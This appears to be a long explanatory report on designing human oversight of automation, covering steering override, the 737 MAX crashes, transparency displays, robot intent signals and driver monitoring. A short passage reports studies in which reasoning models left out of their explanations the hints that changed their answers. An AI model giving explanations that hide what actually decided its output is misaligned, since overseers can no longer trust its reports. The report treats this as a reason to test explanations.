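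Young and Stanton also describe their view as close to a consensus and cite a paper by de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink among its support. But that paper is a debate between colleagues. One wants person and machine to steer together, which is a middle level of automation, and another wants more automation now.

### Sharing or trading the steering

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control, where they work on it at different times. In most automated driving, the car and driver trade control. The car steers while the driver watches, and then the driver steers. In haptic shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the software has chosen, while the wheel stays mechanically linked to the tyres. The driver feels the motor's force and can follow or resist it.

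Abbink argues that the familiar failures of supervision come from trading control back and forth between person and machine. Under shared control, the driver's hands move with the wheel, so the driver can feel the steering falter or follow a bad line and correct it without switching the automation off. In a simulator study he cites, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers using shared control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over the steering left it. He accepts trading in aviation, where, unlike drivers, trained pilots work in pairs with strict procedures and usually have more time.

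De Winter replies that the benefits in ordinary driving are tiny. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers stayed on average 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with haptic help and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which offset some of the safety gain. A machine alone does better if the aim is precise lane-keeping. He adds that the forces may be too weak to feel when the driver is already following the software's path, which leaves the driver unsure whether the system is on. If the software starts to overtake while the driver wants to stay in lane, the two will steer against each other.

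His best evidence concerns emergencies. In another simulator experiment, the software steered around a pedestrian, did nothing, or wrongly steered into oncoming traffic. When it acted correctly, letting it steer alone prevented collisions that still occurred when drivers kept their hands in the process. De Winter uses the results to estimate the collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the software is right 99% of the time and steers into traffic the other 1%:

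| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak guidance | 228 |

The calculation assumes there is an emergency. Software that controls the wheel will sometimes detect a pedestrian who isn't there, and swerving on a clear road can cause a crash. Because emergencies are very rare, even a low rate of false detections could change the comparison. The figures support automatic steering in a real emergency, provided the software can recognise one.

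Abbink's curve experiment also tests a narrow situation. De Winter asks how often a complete sensor failure will happen just before a bend with a driver who doesn't know the system's limits. It will be rare, but drivers are least prepared for rare failures, so frequency alone doesn't determine how important such a failure is.

Petermeijer, who moderates the debate, proposes that the choice should depend on how much warning the car can give. On a motorway, a system that can predict its limits ten seconds ahead can hand the task back in an orderly way. In a city, nobody knows beforehand how much warning the driver will get, so the driver should keep steering with the machine or at least keep hands close to the wheel. In very complex traffic, even shared control may have to switch off. He presents this as a hypothesis and notes that most results come from simulators and that there is little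 evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel also pay attention to the road.

He and his colleagues compared traded and shared control on a test track, with the same software guiding a car close past a parked vehicle. Under traded control, drivers switched the system off by taking over. Under shared control, they corrected the path while the wheel pushed back. Drivers preferred shared control, though either could become annoying in daily use.

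The two opponents disagree less than they seem to. Abbink says traded control is best once a manufacturer accepts responsibility while the automation is active. Their main dispute is therefore over Level 2, where the driver remains responsible for an imperfect machine. The case for shared control is stronger there. The driver must watch the road anyway, so holding the wheel adds little effort, and the system may fail without warning.

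### Steering that stays on

Some cars on sale already allow a modest form of shared control called cooperative steering, in which lane centring stays on while the driver moves the car within its lane. For the IIHS study *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation in the United States between August 2023 and March 2024. The Ford and Nissan/Infiniti systems were cooperative, while those of Tesla and General Motors stopped centring the car when the driver steered. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Tesla driver then had to switch the function back on, but the GM system could resume by itself once the driver returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

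The owners watched videos of their make of car on a clear motorway, passing a pickup and trailer that hugged the lane line, and passing the same pickup after it had swerved in and out of its lane. They then said what they would do. Owners with cooperative steering were 26% more likely than the Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane when passing the steady pickup, and 29% more likely when passing the one that had swerved. They were also less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel, by 40% with the steady pickup and 48% with the one that had swerved. On the clear road, the two groups hardly differed in how they used their hands.

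These percentages make the absolute differences look larger than they are. With the swerving pickup, about 5% of owners with cooperative steering and 10% of the others said they would drive hands-free.

People's predictions of their own behavior are also weak evidence of what they do on the road, especially when they make them at a screen and know that the pickup matters. Buyers choose their cars, and the four brands differ in more than steering, including whether they permit hands-free driving. Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how often people normally drove hands-free and how they said they would steer without the system, but could not remove every difference between Tesla and Nissan customers. The same weakness affects an earlier IIHS survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, in which Tesla and GM users were more likely than Nissan users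 to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

Most owners in all four groups believed that their own system stayed on when they steered. This belief matters for safety whatever caused the other results. If a Tesla driver moves over to give a lorry more room, then lets go believing that the car is still centring itself, nobody is steering. Makers say that switching off prevents confusion about who is in control, but the survey suggests that it can create that confusion. Cooperative steering at least matches what most drivers expect, but it doesn't make them take part, and only 13% to 18% of each group said they preferred to be involved in the steering.

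### How hard should it be to override?

A driver can intervene through the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator, and each needs its own rule. In all four systems that Mueller and colleagues studied, pressing the accelerator suspended the automation until the driver released the pedal, while pressing the brake switched it off until the driver turned it on again. This distinction is sensible because a driver who accelerates may only want to pass a lorry, but one who brakes may have seen that the car is making a mistake.

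Steering is harder to interpret, because hands resting on the wheel produce small forces all the time. A knee or a sneeze can end the automation if the override threshold is too low, but a driver may not be able to turn the wheel quickly enough if it is too high. UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, limits the force needed to override a lane-keeping function to 50 newtons, or 9.5 newton-metres of torque on a wheel with a radius of 19 cm. UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 lane keeping, requires a threshold that prevents unintentional override and accounts for both the strength and duration of the driver's force on the wheel.

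A momentary jerk of the wheel and a deliberate swerve can begin in the same way, so a longer minimum duration for steering input prevents accidental overrides but delays deliberate ones. Some manufacturers make the wheel resist firmly at first and then yield quickly as the driver keeps turning. Mueller and colleagues report that this smooths the change from machine to driver, particularly for someone who was driving hands-free, though nobody yet knows which pattern of resistance drivers understand best.

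A 1972 crash shows why accidental overrides are dangerous. Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was circling near Miami on autopilot while its crew dealt with a faulty landing-gear light. In its 1973 report, the NTSB found that a light push on the control column, perhaps from a pilot turning in his seat, could have switched off altitude hold. Each pilot probably believed that the autopilot was still holding altitude. The airliner descended slowly into the Everglades, and the crew noticed too late. About 100 people died. If a person can override a machine by accident, the machine should signal that it has dropped the task in a way that is hard to miss.

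Rules can also limit the effect of a human command. Regulation No. 157 allows the car to reduce or suppress a driver's input when it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. If a startled driver wrenches the wheel towards a car in the next lane, the system may resist. But if the sensors are wrong, the same rule lets the car block a driver who is trying to correct its mistake.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

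Two airliner crashes killed 346 people after software repeatedly overrode the pilots' commands because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the 737 MAX handled differently from earlier models when its nose was high. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

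The pilots had two ways to override MCAS. Switches on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back electrically, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them. A pair of cut-out switches between the seats stopped all electrical movement of the stabiliser, and the pilots then had to move it with a hand wheel. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped unwanted nose-down movement of the stabiliser on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

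On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after take-off from Jakarta. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, and the crew also faced airspeed and altitude warnings and a control column that shook to signal a stall. The override could work, but only if somebody recognised the problem in time. The day before, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit to help, had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches and continued to their destination.

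By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines to use the switches. The preliminary report of Ethiopia's accident investigators (2019) shows that the crew did so about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the aircraft was nose-heavy and flying fast, with the engines still near take-off power. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it wasn't working. High speed puts a large aerodynamic load on the stabiliser, which can make the wheel too hard to turn. A little over a minute later, the recorder registered brief electrical commands to raise the nose, so the crew had probably turned the power back on. Five seconds after those commands, MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived.

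The investigators disagreed about the crew's role in the accident. Ethiopia's final report of 2022 attributes the accident to repeated commands from MCAS. In its comments on that report, the NTSB accepted MCAS as a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including managing engine power. Both findings can be true, because a procedure that works for a crew that acts quickly and keeps the speed down can still be a poor safeguard if an ordinary crew is unlikely to carry it out among so many alarms.

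Boeing had counted on pilots recognising the problem quickly. According to the NTSB's safety recommendations of September 2019, Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, compared with the four assumed in official guidance. A designer who relies on an override for safety should test it with every alarm sounding and measure the time from the first sign of the fault until the machine is back under control, because pressing the switch takes up only a small part of that time.

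The redesigned MCAS, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high-nose event, and weakly enough that the pilot can always counter it by pulling on the column. With these changes, the pilot's command overrides the system's even if the pilot never works out what is wrong.

### When the machine should win

Automatic emergency braking supports the opposite rule. It overrides a driver who has failed to brake, and it may wait until a collision is about 0.8 seconds away. At 50 km/h, the obstacle is then about 11 metres ahead. With immediate full braking on a dry road, at 9 metres per second squared, the car needs just under 11 metres to stop. A driver who takes one second to react will hit the obstacle before touching the pedal, so the system cannot wait for the driver's approval.

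Abbink and de Winter disagree about what emergency braking proves. Abbink regards it as protection at the limits of human ability, separate from the question of who should do the ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of excluding an awkward counterexample. Abbink has the stronger argument, because drivers don't hold down the accelerator and rely on the emergency brake to keep a safe distance. The system therefore doesn't take them out of the task as continuous automation does. But de Winter is right that keeping a person in control at every moment would make cars less safe.

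Emergency braking also differs from MCAS in ways that justify its priority. An imminent crash is fairly easy to detect, braking is nearly always the right response, and the intervention ends within seconds. The system can still brake hard for no reason, and the car may then be hit from behind, so the designer has to set a strict trigger and limit how long the braking lasts. Letting drivers switch the function off in advance, as some Ford cars did, is a separate decision from letting them cancel it in the last second.

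Railways have gone further in letting automatic braking overrule the driver, because a train can usually stop on its track without creating a new danger. Britain's older Automatic Warning System sounded a horn as a train approached a signal at caution or danger, and applied the brakes unless the driver pressed a button. Drivers on busy lines pressed it many times a day. On 5 October 1999, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. The driver who passed the signal had acknowledged the warnings. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (2001) found that automatic train protection would have prevented the collision. This system calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before the signal. It brakes if the train goes faster, and the driver cannot cancel the braking by acknowledging a warning.

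## Show what the machine perceives, intends and cannot do

People can't use an override well unless they know what the machine is doing. A supervisor needs to know what mode the machine is in, what it has detected, what it will do next, how certain its assessments are, and what the supervisor needs to do. Human factors researchers call an interface transparent to the extent that it provides this information.

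*How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) sets six goals for a car's interface. The paper uses "interface" to include the feel of the pedals and the car's movements as well as its screens. The interface should make clear what the automation can do and is doing, build trust that matches its ability, keep the driver attentive enough, avoid surprises, reduce stress and be easy to use. These goals can conflict, since more reliable automation makes drivers more comfortable but also slower to respond.

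### From questions to display requirements

The table groups the main information needs that Carsten and Martens identify under the five questions.

| Question | What the driver needs to know |
|---|---|
| What mode is it in? | Whether the car controls its speed, its steering or both, and when either function switches off |
| What has it detected? | Whether it is receiving the input it needs, such as lane markings |
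| What will it do next? | Whether it can change lanes, overtake, handle a roundabout or change the route |
| How sure is it? | Whether it can cope with the situation ahead |
| What does it need from me? | Whether the driver must hold the wheel, may look away or may sleep, and whether a warning will come in time |

The SAE level alone doesn't meet these needs. Drivers can't tell from "Level 2", for instance, whether the car can change lanes. They should be able to check the mode in one short glance, and the car needs to signal a change of mode with a sound as well as a visual sign.

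Some cars that Carsten and Martens reviewed did not warn drivers clearly when the automation stopped working. In the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class of the time, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the lane-keeping function stopped working properly. Some systems made no sound when they disengaged. A driver who was watching the road, as Level 2 requires, would probably miss the change and notice only when the car began to drift.

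Tesla's display had the opposite problem. It showed the surrounding vehicles and lane markings in detail, but to find a hazard the car had missed, the driver had to compare the display with the road and notice what wasn't shown. Carsten and Martens thought the display was better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene, and more suitable for Levels 3 and 4.

Showing what the car detects also doesn't reveal what it is about to get wrong. A car may display the lane markings correctly and still leave its lane. It may take a bend safely behind a slower vehicle, then fail on the same bend at a higher speed with no vehicle ahead. Drivers cannot easily learn such a limit from experience. Where the designer knows the limit, it is better to prevent the function from working outside it, for example by using map data to block activation on unsuitable roads.

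### Actions, reasons and forecasts

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what a machine can show into three levels, based on the three parts of situation awareness. Suppose a delivery robot finds its usual corridor blocked:

- Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed action: "Taking the east corridor."
- Level 2 adds its reasons and constraints: "A pallet is blocking the west corridor."
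- Level 3 adds the outcome it predicts, with the uncertainty: "Two minutes late, or more if the lift is busy."

When time is short, a supervisor may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to always increase trust, because a good display of an unreliable machine should reduce it. A display's value depends on how often people accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A display that improves only acceptance of correct advice may just be making people more compliant.

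Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested both in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and offered an alternative. Every participant used three versions of the display, each for eight missions. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information that participants could check, such as intelligence reports.

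*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports the results. The first row below is calculated from the improvements given in the review.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Giving reasons helped people accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Showing uncertainty as well gave them further help in rejecting wrong plans, but made no significant difference to how often they accepted correct ones. Neither workload nor response time increased.

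Even with the fullest display, participants accepted about one wrong plan in five. The experiment's design also favoured transparency, because the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave people good reason to check it, and because the information supporting its recommendations was always accurate. A robot with a faulty sensor would show faulty reasons. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, although it was wrong equally often with both.

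Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that one extra detail could undo the benefit of showing people an agent's reasons. Sixty people guided a simulated convoy while an agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestions. A second also saw the reason for each, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and how many hours ago it had been reported. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the reason, but the number rose again when they also saw the report's age. The age was accurate but ambiguous, since fog reported six hours ago may or may not have cleared.

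According to Bhaskara, trust was lowest in the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions and highest in the group that saw the most information. A designer who chose the display that users trusted most would therefore have passed over the one with the fewest of these errors.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes for themselves. An independent view of the situation may therefore help a supervisor more than a fuller account of the machine's reasoning.

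Several of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed found that showing the machine's reasons improved performance, but further information did not reliably add to the benefit and sometimes reduced it. A later review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), found promising effects on awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people supervised a machine or responded to its proposals. Many of the participants relied mainly on a screen for information. A driver at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during each second spent reading a screen, so the workload finding may not hold for cars.

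### When to show uncertainty

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a display that continuously showed how well an automated car could drive itself. In a simulator, 59 Swedish drivers travelled through snow, one group with the display and one without. Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the car less, which the researchers took as a sign that their trust better matched the car's ability.

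The result is encouraging for Level 3, where drivers may look away. At Level 2, looking at the road less is a risk, and whether the display reduces missed failures overall depends on how many failures the car can predict. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers without the display miss 20% of failures. Drivers with it miss 5% of the failures it announces but 80% of the rest, because they have come to rely on it. If the display announces 90% of failures, they miss only 12.5% overall, but if it announces half, they miss 42.5%. With these numbers, the display has to announce more than 80% of failures before drivers miss fewer with it than without it. A car can fairly easily detect that snow is obscuring the lane markings, but a pedestrian it has failed to detect does not raise its estimate of uncertainty at all.

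Users may not like an uncertainty display even when it helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, found that operators performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, but usability seemed to fall. A related study, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. Designers can keep such a display simple by showing uncertainty only when it changes what the person should do. For example, a car could display "Lane markings unclear: steer now" instead of "72% confident", so that the driver doesn't have to work out the consequences.

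### Explaining what the machine did

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) compared spoken messages in a driving simulator with 64 participants. A message just before the car braked automatically could describe the action ("The car is braking"), give the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), or do both. Participants who heard only the action drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

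This is probably because drivers can already feel the car brake, so "The car is braking" adds little, while "Obstacle ahead" tells them where to look. The combined message gives them more to process at a busy moment. It could still be worth the annoyance in a rare emergency, but probably not for routine slowdowns.

All this assumes that the stated reason is the real one. A robot that follows written rules can record and display which rule stopped it. A neural network trained to drive has no such rule to look up. Its designers may train it to produce a written explanation along with its path, but the explanation can sound sensible even if it had no influence on the path.

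*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path rely on that reasoning. Removing the data on the car's own motion and navigation route sharply reduced the quality of the plans, while removing the written reasoning made only a small difference. The models had learned to plan mostly from the motion and route data. Such a car might display "Slowing for the cyclist" when its plan mainly continued its earlier deceleration. The driver would wrongly conclude that the car had taken the cyclist into account.

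Language models show a similar gap. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, put hints into test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These were text questions, so the percentages don't carry over to cars or robots, but they show that a fluent explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

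Developers can train a model so that its explanations match its actions more closely, but a matching explanation may still not give the real cause. A model might write "Stopping for the red light" and then stop only because the car ahead did. Engineers can test for this in simulation by changing the signal to green, leaving everything else the same and checking whether the car still stops. Until an explanation passes such tests, it is safer to display the planned path sent to the motors and the detections the braking system uses. Both can be wrong about the world, but they show what the machine is acting on.

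### Showing a robot's intentions

Someone who works near a mobile robot often has no screen and no supervisory role, but still needs to know where the robot will go. The robot can show this through its movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early in the movement.

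Suppose a robot arm is about to reach for one of two cups standing side by side. The predictable path is nearly straight, so for the first half of the movement either cup could be the target. A legible path to the right-hand cup swings out to the right from the start. This path is longer, but a worker can tell earlier which cup the robot will take and reach for the other one sooner. When Dragan and colleagues later had people work with a robot that moved in different ways (*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2015), legible motion led to smoother collaboration than predictable motion. Motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions could make coordination worse. Legible motion helps less where the robot has only one plausible goal or no room to swing out.

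Lights are cheap and visible from a distance, but people have to know what they mean. *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions* (Hart et al., 2020) compared an LED turn signal on a mobile robot with an on-screen virtual head that looked in the direction of travel. Both were meant to show people which way the robot would pass them, and people interpreted the head more easily. A flashing light on a robot could mean that it is turning, has a fault or wants someone to move, so a site with several makes of robot needs one code for all of them.

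If a robot projects its route onto the floor, people don't have to learn a code to know where it is going. For *That's on my mind!* (2015), Chadalavada and colleagues fitted a robotic forklift with a projector that showed its path and the space it was about to occupy. This improved how people responded to meeting the forklift. But a projection can be hard to see in bright light or on a cluttered floor, and it can warn someone round a corner only if it reaches past the corner before the robot does.

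Augmented reality can draw a robot's planned movement in three dimensions. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movement would hit blocks on a table (*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*). Some saw the movement drawn over the real arm through a headset. They were 16% more accurate than people using the next best method and took 62% less time. In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (2018), Walker and colleagues found that several such designs also helped people work more efficiently near a flying robot. But a headset helps only the person wearing it, and visitors and colleagues without one also need to see what the robot is about to do. Augmented reality therefore suits programming and maintenance better than work in an open warehouse.

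A remote operator has the different problem of noticing when something in the robot's surroundings needs attention. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, had people solve puzzles while searching a mock disaster site with a wheeled robot, which they could drive themselves or let follow a set route. In one of two trials, the screen also showed scores from 0 to 1 for radiation, signs of human activity and noise in the robot's laser sensor. With the scores, the 14 people included in the analysis switched between driving modes faster when the situation changed, reported a lower workload and had more trust in their understanding of the scene. They did not find significantly more victims or complete the route significantly more often.

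The evidence for these benefits is weaker than it looks. Ruan and colleagues tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests. Under the strictest common correction, none of the results would be statistically significant, because the threshold would be about 0.004 and their lowest p-value was 0.007. A warning sound also played when a score rose, so the sound alone may explain the faster reactions. The study supports drawing an operator's attention to changes, but it doesn't show that this particular set of scores helps.

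### How mode confusion develops: Ford's BlueCruise

Before Ford launched BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain roads, it studied how well drivers understood such systems. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* uses unredacted company documents to describe the research. In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, the equivalent system from General Motors. One in four wrongly believed the system would correct the car's position if automatic steering failed and the car left its lane. Eighty percent did not notice the first request to take the wheel, a flashing green light, but they noticed later warnings.

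In 2019, Ford tested its own system on a California highway. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60% wrongly believed the car would return itself to its lane. When Ford simulated an event that required them to take the wheel, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

These errors concern different questions on the supervisor's list. A driver who presses the wrong button may be mistaken about the mode. A driver who expects the car to return to its lane may know the mode but not what the system does in it. A driver who misses the green light doesn't know that the car needs help. Green was a poor choice for that message because it usually means that all is well.

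Ford says it improved the graphics and messages before the launch in 2021. It also says that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after one drive, and that it has found no sign of confusion among customers since. General Motors says the 2018 results don't reflect its current system. We therefore can't use the early figures to estimate how many drivers misunderstand either product today. But it is easier to answer questions about a system right after a drive than to remember the answers months later, when the car starts to drift.

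A crash near Toledo, Ohio, shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards what a driver believed. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer, was in the passenger seat of their 2025 F-150 pickup. His account comes from a court filing contesting a traffic ticket, and hers comes from Ford's initial report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

1. By her account, they were using BlueCruise when the truck began to drift out of its lane.
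2. She said her husband tried to switch the system off, but it stayed on.
3. He tapped the brakes as he merged onto an exit ramp, in The Wall Street Journal's telling, and the truck accelerated. It hit a guardrail and rolled over.
4. In his court filing, he blamed a cruise-control malfunction. He later paid a fine on a reduced charge.

Ford then told NHTSA that the truck's data contradicted this account, showing that the driver had switched off cruise control before the impact and pressed the accelerator all the way down. According to Ford, neither cruise control nor BlueCruise was active in the last 20 seconds, and any confusion was about the pedals. NHTSA declined to comment while its investigation continued.

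If the couple are right, the main fault was that the system did not give up control, and a better display would not have solved it. If Ford is right, the driver pressed the wrong pedal. He may also have believed that cruise control was still on, though nobody has established this. A driver who believes this could attribute the acceleration to cruise control and press harder on what he thinks is the brake. The belief would be understandable, because Carsten and Martens list a car speeding up as it leaves a motorway as a typical automation surprise. A spoken "Cruise off, you are driving" would address the mistaken belief, and a display of full accelerator input might show the driver that he was pressing the wrong pedal, if he had time to look.

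BlueCruise also had a limit that drivers were unlikely to guess. Ford told NHTSA that it had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary objects when the car was traveling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or above, so that it would not brake for bridges and overhead signs. Ford said that automatic emergency braking still worked at those speeds. In two crashes in 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, and three people died. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.

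Ford says that both drivers had ignored warnings for about 30 seconds, so one more message might not have helped them. But a driver whose car slows for a stopped vehicle at 90 km/h has no reason to expect that it won't at 105. The car measures its own speed and could show "Does not slow for stopped vehicles" whenever that is true. Capping the speed would be safer and would follow Carsten and Martens's advice to keep a function within the conditions it can handle.

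### A sample display for a warehouse robot

For example, a robot carries pallets through a warehouse at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its laser scanner sweeps the area just above the floor. Workers walk across its route, and one of them, who carries a tablet, can help when the robot gets stuck.

| Element | What people see or hear | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | "Driving", "Paused: will move again" or "Off: needs restart", on the robot and the tablet, with a sound at each change | A robot standing still may start without warning, and people looking elsewhere miss a silent change |
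| Path | The floor area it will occupy in the next three seconds, projected up to 4.5 metres ahead | Workers need no training or headset to see where it will go |
| Detection | A mark on the floor beside any person it is giving way to | Someone without a mark should not assume that the robot will stop |
| Cause of a stop | "Pallet in path", taken from the signal that stopped the robot | The cause tells the worker where to look, and a generated explanation might be wrong |
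| Uncertainty | "Position unclear: driving slowly", only when it affects the robot's behaviour | A constant percentage would leave workers to interpret it |
| Known limit | "Cannot detect raised loads", shown in areas where forklifts work | The scanner sees only what is near the floor, and workers can't infer this from the robot's usual behaviour |
| Request | "Clear the pallet or approve a detour. Robot will wait." | The worker learns what to do and what happens if nobody answers |

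The mark for detected people needs the most careful testing, because a worker who sees it may step closer to the robot. The robot must therefore use the same detection to control its brakes, and the mark must disappear at once when the robot stops detecting the person. If the designer can't guarantee both, the mark is better left out and the worker can rely on the projected path. The tablet doesn't show the robot's full camera view with a box round every object, because the worker would have to search it for the one object that matters.

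## Keep a driver attentive while the car steers

A display helps only drivers who look at it, and drivers using partial automation must also keep watching the road. Because people gradually stop watching, carmakers fit driver monitoring systems, which use sensors to judge from a driver's eyes, head or hands whether they are paying attention. The car warns a driver who seems inattentive, and if the warnings fail, it slows down or turns the automation off.

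### From camera to slowdown

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise monitors the driver's attention. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face. Software uses the direction of the head and eyes to estimate which zone of the car the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, central screen, instrument panel, a side window or the footwell. Ford counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the windscreen, so a look anywhere else starts a timer.

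After 5 seconds the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. A driver who is looking at the instrument panel gets the visual warning first and the chime 3 seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, it slows to 10 km/h if it detects the lane lines and no vehicle is ahead, or brakes to a complete stop if it can't detect the lines.

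Other makers have chosen very different timings. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven systems on sale in about 2017. Tesla's had the most stages. It began with a written reminder to hold the wheel, and the first beeps came 15 seconds later. After 30 seconds the car started to slow and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive, and after 37 seconds it switched on the hazard lights. A car at 100 km/h covers about a kilometre in 37 seconds. Volvo's system gave one warning with no further stages, and Infiniti's apparently did not react to an inattentive driver.

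Slowing the car is a poor last resort on a motorway, because it can create the kind of obstacle that other supervised cars fail to detect. Disabling automated steering for the rest of the drive is safer, provided the driver has already taken the wheel. It also gives the driver a reason to respond earlier next time.

### What each sensor misses

| Sensor | Inattention it misses | Attention it misreads |
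|---|---|---|
| Steering torque (the turning force on the wheel) | A driver who holds or nudges the wheel while looking elsewhere, or hangs a weight on it | Hands that rest on the wheel without turning it |
| Head pose | Eyes that drop to a phone while the head stays still | A turned head with the eyes still on the road |
| Eye tracking | A phone held in front of the road, or a wandering mind | Mirror checks, and eyes hidden by sunglasses or glare |

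Torque sensing is cheap because the car already measures steering force. In 2017, most carmakers relied on it or on similar signs of steering. Of the systems Cabrall and colleagues compared, only General Motors' Super Cruise used a camera that faced the driver. A fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016 had already shown the weakness of torque sensing. The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

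Combining sensors closes some of these gaps. A camera can detect a driver who looks down while holding the wheel, and a torque or touch sensor can confirm that the driver's hands are on the wheel. Ford combined gaze with torque only in BlueCruise's hands-required mode. In hands-free mode, the system relied on gaze alone once it was running.

### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 120 km/h in a 113 km/h zone. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, although the road was straight and lit and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at that speed.

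The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The NTSB recovered a record of where he looked in the last 5 seconds:

1. Screen for 1.4 seconds, then road for 0.4.
2. Screen for 1.6 seconds, then road for 0.4.
3. Screen for 1.0 second, then road for 0.2, until the impact.

He watched the road for one second in total. (Another passage of the report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, which matches his longest single glance.) The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA's design guidelines recommend for one glance, so a strict limit on single glances would also have missed this pattern.

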